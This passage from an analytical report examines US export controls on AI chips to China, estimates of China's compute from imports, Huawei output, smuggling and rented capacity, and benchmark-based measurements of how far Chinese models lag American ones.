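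Renting chips was legal for much longer. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS decided that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, long before anyone trained large models on rented chips.

The November 2026 rule narrows this exemption. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 add up to 32 million TPP, so the rule would cover a cluster little more than a third of that size.

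Morrison Foerster adds several details:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive.
- Operators that already supply this much computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for many American buyers.

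The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government had stopped enforcing it.

A customer can stay under a threshold for rented compute by spreading its work over many small rentals. Tang and Tran described this weakness before BIS chose a threshold. Experts they consulted thought that if a project could run on ten separate clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower. That would subject many ordinary customers, including academics and start-ups, to more monitoring. Counting linked data centres together solves part of the problem, but it doesn't catch a customer who rents from several unconnected operators.

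### Chip controls and equipment controls

The United States also restricts the machines and components China needs to make its own chips. The October 2022 rule covered equipment for producing advanced chips and limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories. In December 2024 BIS added more types of equipment and extended its authority over some machines made abroad, "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

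A ban on chip sales stops new shipments at once, but buyers can keep using the chips they already own. They feel the effect within a year or two, as those chips fall behind and they need more for the next model. DeepSeek, for example, released V3, trained on H800s, more than a year after the October 2023 rule had put that chip over the limit.

Equipment controls take many years to have their full effect. A factory can keep using the machines it has, and a new leading-edge factory takes four or five years to build even with free access to equipment. Buyers can also stockpile machines. When companies asked for more time to adjust to the 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese factories acquire key machines first. The effect of the controls grows as the rest of the world moves to chips that older machines cannot make economically.

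High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged alongside an AI chip's processor, falls between the two. Chinese chip designers had been buying it from foreign suppliers, and the December 2024 rule restricted sales of memory sold separately from AI chips. That restriction starts to affect Chinese chip production when stockpiles run out, much sooner than a shortage of chipmaking machines would.

Each kind of control depends on the other. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that chip controls could give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill the gap in the market, and equipment controls limit how many chips those suppliers can make. In the lag formula, chip sales mostly determine the size of the compute gap over the next few years. Equipment controls affect how fast China's compute can grow after that, and so whether the lag stays constant or keeps increasing. Permitting H200 sales eased the chip controls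 and left the equipment controls in place.

### Why a fixed threshold becomes stricter

A fixed threshold becomes more restrictive as chips improve, even if officials don't change it. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would have 96% of the A100's speed, but only 30% of the H100's and 13% of the B200's.

Chip speeds grow by a factor of about 1.41 a year, so a fixed limit halves relative to the best chip's speed every two years. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 is also fixed. It allows 58% of the B200's speed, and will allow a smaller share of the best chip's speed with each new generation unless BIS raises it.

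Citing the growth of training compute makes this effect sound stronger than it is. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of that growth, so a limit on the speed of each chip removes only that quarter. A developer can still buy more of the permitted chips, although the density limit makes them costly and supply may run short. The growth rates cited in arguments for the controls therefore apply more directly to rules that limit total quantity, such as the 50% cap and the 12 million TPP threshold.

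Over time, a fixed threshold also catches products it was not meant to restrict. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS exempted chips that are not made or marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800, and let faster ones go to China after the 25-day notice. As gaming cards improve, more will pass 4,800, so BIS has to keep adjusting the rule to maintain its original scope.

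### What officials said the rules were for

In 2022 and 2023 BIS said it imposed the controls to keep China from using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations and carry out mass surveillance. It named large AI models as a particular concern because they could help with all of these, and denied that the controls were meant to protect American companies from competition.

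One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS agreed that some weapons do, but argued that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, need better chips. It also restricted commercial buyers, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which purchases were purely civilian.

Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead but now needed "as large a lead as possible". BIS called its controls consistent with that policy. A fixed threshold suits this aim because the gap in chip speed widens as American chips improve, without any change to the rules. Keeping a lead of only a couple of generations would require raising the threshold as those chips improve.

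The January 2026 rule reads more like the older approach. BIS still refers to maintaining American technological superiority, but says the licence conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding that of the United States. That is a much easier goal than keeping the largest possible lead. The conditions also depend on exporters confirming that a buyer is not military, a distinction that BIS had found hard to make in 2023.

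Supporters of the H200 sales also hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran see no sign that this is working, since China is still trying to replace those chips. They consider it unresolved whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. A Chinese model that matches last year's American one would mean the policy had failed if the aim was a cap, but could mean it had succeeded if the aim was a one-year delay.

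### The measures before Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill as of 9 December, so none of the measures was law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days. A year earlier, however, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

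The **AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Those chips already face a presumption of denial, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that rule during that time.

The **Chip Security Act** would require companies to track their chips after sale, to make smuggling harder. It would not change which chips are legal to sell. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia already has software that can report which country some of its chips are in. Early versions of such technology were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, so they could show that a chip had left its approved region but not always which side of a border it was on.

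The **MATCH Act** would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes McGuire as saying that the final text is softer than the original, though it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important machines that China can currently buy. He also points to a provision requiring the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which would give a statutory basis to a requirement that BIS had introduced by regulation three weeks earlier.

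## Estimating how much compute China has

The export rules show which sales are legal, but not how many chips Chinese companies have. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up every known source and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
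| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk presents the last range as a 90% interval, but its ends are almost exactly the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones. The range is probably too wide, because all four estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once unless their errors are correlated.

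A second article in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared numbers only after finishing, though the second says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if 8-bit. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million.

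### Legal imports

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts that reveal their sales to China. Nearly half of it comes from 1.5 million Nvidia H20s. These chips provide only 224,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. Running models depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so China is better placed to run them than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

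These imports had largely stopped by mid-2025. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and after Washington allowed the sales again, Beijing restricted them.

The figure for 2026 depends on how many H200s China imports. ChinaTalk left pending orders out of its count because nobody had confirmed them. According to McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The total in the table would more than double. Actual imports could be anywhere from almost none to three million.

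### Chinese chips and foreign parts

Huawei supplies 78% of the compute from Chinese chip designers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips was 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or roughly 170,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI based its Huawei estimate on how much memory the company could get for each type of chip.

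Chinese factories did not make all the parts in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. A teardown found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC silicon in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its sale to China.

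The memory in Huawei's chips roughly indicates how much the company depended on foreign factories. The 653,000 910Cs of 2025 provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use stockpiled or smuggled memory in another 430,000 910Cs and 80,000 newer chips in 2026. These would provide about 370,000 H100-equivalents, two-fifths of Huawei's output for the year. Epoch AI calls the part of this estimate based on smuggled memory highly speculative.

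### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that 159,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The total is higher than ChinaTalk's mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the compute smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, which together account for 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. The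 second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gave 700,000.

Two cases make up 90% of those 282,000 H100-equivalents. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that the missing chips never reached China.

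Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

CNAS (2025), Scharre's think tank, earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, those chips supplied 10% of China's training compute and 6% of its inference compute.

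Epoch AI gives no figure for 2026. It points out that US authorities have disrupted several large smuggling operations and that looser rules may have reduced the incentive to smuggle, so the growth in 2025 may not have continued.

### Rented computing

Rented computing is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate adds up data centres abroad that Chinese companies built or reserved, mostly in South-East Asia, and allows for unreported ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

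*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, finds that the public evidence is consistent with Chinese customers using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from US cloud companies. Those companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, and the range is calculated after subtracting what American AI labs rent.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that distance should hardly matter for training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, since the heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips at the same site. Moonshot's reaction to the November 2026 licensing rule also suggests that rented chips matter for building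 models.

### China and the United States compared

Since 2022, about seven times as much AI compute has ended up in the United States (72% of the world total) as in China (about 10%, including China's own chips), according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate from customs records. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China is consistent with this, at 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the rented compute raises China's share to 14% and narrows the gap to about fivefold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all of China.

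The gap is much larger when analysts compare single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, then worked out which chips Huawei would have had available when each building opened. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents when complete, and Horinger's present capacity would be between 4% and 5% of that.

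Horinger has only part of China's compute. It had about 11% of Huawei's 910Cs by August 2026, and because it runs on Huawei chips, the count leaves out all of China's Nvidia hardware. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites match or slightly exceed Horinger. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes another site, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou.

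The comparison does show that China's compute is more scattered, which makes a very large training run harder to organise. But even Horinger would be big enough for the largest known run, Grok 4's. That run used 246 million H100-hours, which Horinger could supply in about four months if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's.

### What limits Chinese production

Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei, if Huawei uses only HBM made in China. Nvidia's chips also do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so Nvidia produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Chinese factories should have narrowed the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1%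 of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only 11%.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by giving half of its 2026 chips a slower kind of memory. These chips can process a user's prompt quickly but are less suited to generating the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

Manufacturing yield, the share of processors that work, is another limit. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a processor, then

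yield = e^(−d × A)

where A is the processor's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI takes a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. On the same production line, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work. The formula gives 18% for the two large pieces of silicon in the 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the newer Ascend 950, which probably explains why Huawei shrank them. US controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, so it fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

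Energy efficiency is poor too, but that matters less in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,190 expected at Colossus 2 when complete. Tom's Hardware reported a similar gap in 2025, with Huawei's 384-chip system using 2.3 times as much power per unit of compute as one of Nvidia's. A million H100-equivalents would need 2.1 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency and about 0.8 at Colossus 2's.

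China can supply that power more easily than most countries. According to SemiAnalysis, the generating capacity it has added since 2011 equals that of the entire US grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this expansion could help China narrow the AI gap. Electricity can compensate for inefficient chips, but not for chips Huawei can't make. Hardware is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and that Colossus 2 will cost about $32,000.

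Software reduces the value of the chips further. Programmers use Huawei's chips through software called CANN, which Epoch AI considers years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. But Shan and Patel (2026), who tested a newer chip for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Their tests and DeepSeek's recent releases suggest that the software has improved quickly, at least for running models.

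### Running a model and training one

In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is evidence about inference, where a company can divide users among many small groups of chips and replace a group that fails. Training, however, uses thousands of chips together for weeks, so slow connections or unreliable software can hold up the whole run.

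TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would add about as much compute as Horinger has now. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

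Other developers have had more success. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. The parameter count doesn't show how much compute the run took. Huawei chips are also still worth less for training than Nvidia chips that add up to the same number of H100-equivalents.

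### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia's Huang has long argued that the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, and has called the shift a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Sales figures support part of his argument. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute after H20 exports paused.

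The evidence on software is even stronger. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, so its engineers adapt their programs to Huawei's chips and find faults that Huawei can then fix. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI describes the same cycle but thinks it has barely begun.

Defenders of the controls answer that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet Chinese demand. Extra demand cannot raise output much while memory and chipmaking machines are short, and US controls cover both. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, but an output below 4% of Nvidia's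 does not support that.

Demand could still matter in the longer run, because sales fund new factories and research. Huawei plans to get around its lack of advanced chipmaking machines by stacking layers of circuitry, and much of the equipment for this is outside US controls. Besi, a Dutch maker of such equipment, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

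The United States permitted H200 sales in January 2026, which partly tested the argument that the ban was driving Chinese companies to Huawei. If it was, lifting it should have brought some of them back to Nvidia. DeepSeek still planned its large Huawei order eight months later, and the Chinese government kept steering buyers towards domestic chips. There is little sign that the change altered Chinese plans. But it came after years of restrictions, when buyers had reason to expect another reversal, and Beijing was limiting purchases, so this doesn't show what Chinese companies would have done if the United States had never restricted sales.

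The controls on chip sales have probably sped up Huawei's software development and secured its customers. So far, the controls on memory and equipment have hurt Huawei much more than this has helped, by slowing its production. Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

### A constant gap or frozen compute

We can use the figures above to test roughly which case of the lag formula China is closer to in 2026. China began the year with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and the world had about 20 million. Nvidia's output alone would raise the world's stock to 43 million, or 2.15 times as much.

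| What China adds in 2026 | Growth of its stock | Gap with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 1.5 times | widens 1.4 times |
| Huawei's output, and smuggling at the 2025 rate | 1.7 times | widens 1.2 times |
| Both, and three million H200s | 3.4 times | narrows by over a third |

The first two rows slightly understate how fast the gap widens, because they leave out chips made by Google and other companies. On the logarithmic scale that the lag formula uses, both rows are between half and three-quarters of the way from frozen compute to a constant gap. China's position in 2026 is therefore closer to a constant gap than to frozen compute, but it falls a little further behind each year.

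China could move towards frozen compute in 2027 and 2028. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad, the loss would exceed Huawei's entire output for the year. By 2028, Huawei's million H100-equivalents a year would increase China's stock of compute by a third at most, while the world's stock would probably double. How close China comes to the frozen case depends mainly on how many H200s it imports and how much compute it can still rent.

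## Checking the predicted delay against Chinese models

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Scharre predicted that a developer held to old chips would be two to three years behind by the late 2020s. He assumed much stricter rules than the United States applied, so the difference doesn't by itself show that export controls have failed. Some of the difference may also come from how researchers measure a lag.

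### How researchers measure a lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower. Scores within one point count as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of December 2025, scored 145. The leading American models scored about the same until April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 147. Qwen3-Max was therefore about eight months behind.

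A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and its low was four months. The seven-month average covers the whole cycle, while a comparison made on the day of a Chinese release measures the lag just after it has dropped.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

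p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

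Both methods reduce a model's performance to one number, so the measured lag depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weighted five fields equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Different weights would change the lag for any model that is strong in some fields and weak in others.

### Estimates since 2023

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so some researchers measure the gap between open and closed models instead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does this for hacking skills, using GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, and so did CAISI in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). DeepSeek estimated the gap for V4 in its own technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations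 quotes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Date | Model | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model each day | Broad index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own assessment | 3 to 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
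| From January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Broad index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

CAISI doesn't give a lag in months for GLM-5.2. The six months in the table is the time between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, the American model CAISI considers most similar.

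The estimates show no clear trend. UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so by its tests open-weight models had narrowed the gap. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and new barriers to copying American models.

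### How the choice of test changes the answer

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two sets of tests disagree because V4 did much better on some kinds of test than others:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
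| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

When the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show how far ahead they are. Published questions can also end up in training data, and developers can practise for a test they know. The last two problems don't affect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it had set the model up correctly.

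Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits the same pattern. The company placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This is good evidence that widely used benchmarks make trailing developers' models look closer to the frontier than they are. That bias doesn't explain the whole difference between the measured lag and Scharre's prediction, though, since CAISI still found a lag of only six to eight months on its broader tests.

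The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that those two models were 37 and 7 days old, respectively, but doubts that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that K3 overturned the belief that China lags by six to eight months.

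On harder tests, however, K3 fell well behind some American models. K3 solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, the American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

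The front-end ranking reflects which results people prefer to look at, which is useful to a company choosing a coding tool. The second pair of tests is more informative for someone worried about cyberattacks. K3 did beat GLM-5.2 on both, so it was a real advance among open-weight models.

A small difference in score can also mean a long lag. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3-Max scored 8.7 points, or 6%, below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8.7-point gap takes more than seven months to close.

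The same scores can give different estimates of the delay. The open-weight models that trailed by four months in early 2026 were 8 points behind on average, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The estimates differ partly because American models improve in jumps. Just after a jump, the gap in points is wide, but the newest American model that a follower can match may be only a few months old.

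If American progress is speeding up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

### Chips that the rules did not stop

In Scharre's model, each year of missed chip progress adds four months to the lag, so the model predicts an eight-month lag for a developer whose chips are two years behind. Chinese companies were often about two years behind or less. They bought H800s legally in 2023, smuggled newer chips and rented others abroad.

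The simpler formula based on the compute gap gives a similar result. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, lags of seven and eight months correspond to compute gaps of about fivefold and sixfold. Those are close to the estimated gap between the two countries, but the agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the implied gap depends on how fast methods improve. If they improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, an eight-month lag would imply a 14-fold gap.

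If the allegations against Moonshot are true, Chinese companies' access to restricted chips continued into 2026. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports claims that the company used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop K3. A few days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor. K3 may therefore be weak evidence of what a company can do without such chips.

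### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025, more than two years after the first controls. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released in September 2024 and scored 137, and o1, which was released in December and scored 143. R1 therefore appeared four months after an American model with a lower score and one month after one with a higher score, although the margins of error on the three scores partly overlap.

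Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed, and a comparison with xAI supports their view. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that Grok 3, which xAI announced four weeks later, took 3.5 × 10^26, nearly 90 times as much. Grok 3 still scored 138.7 on this index, slightly below R1. Part of the explanation is that R1 was a reasoning model, and at the time reasoning improved scores for little extra compute.

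Defenders of the controls answer that DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, before the United States restricted them. V3's final training run used less than 1% of the legally imported computing power that ChinaTalk later counted in China. The controls left too many chips in the country to prevent a run of that size.

V3's efficiency also looks less surprising given the earlier rate of progress. GPT-4 was released 21 months before V3 and took about six times as much compute to train. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result has historically fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, it falls about sixfold in 21 months, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with V3's compute just by keeping up with the trend.

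But V3 did better than that. An updated version from March 2025 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a closer match, with a score of 130 in June 2024 and an estimated 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The V3 update scored higher nine months later with an eighth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 16 a year. That is far above the historical rate, but only at the low end of the 16- to 60-fold range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Claude speculative. DeepSeek's own models may also be part of the reason recent estimates of progress are high.

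R1's timing had more to do with strategy. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says DeepSeek turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. Post-training still took little compute at the time. DeepSeek later fell further behind. Its V3.2 model scored 145 in December 2025, a level that American models had passed more than seven months earlier, and the following spring CAISI put V4 eight months behind. Growing compute needs would explain the wider gap, but so would American companies learning to train reasoning models well.

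In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek did not need more chips. However, they don't show how much better V3 would have been with more chips, and a founder who wants to buy chips has a reason to stress the shortage.

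The evidence fits the second reading better. V3 and R1 disproved the claim that the controls would keep Chinese companies far from the frontier in the short term. But they could not show what happens when a company has used up its stock of good chips and needs to do a much larger training run.

### Learning from American models

Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute. Two Republican committee chairmen concluded in a report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Moonshot faced similar accusations over K3. American companies and politicians have an interest in this explanation because it makes Chinese results look less like independent achievements.

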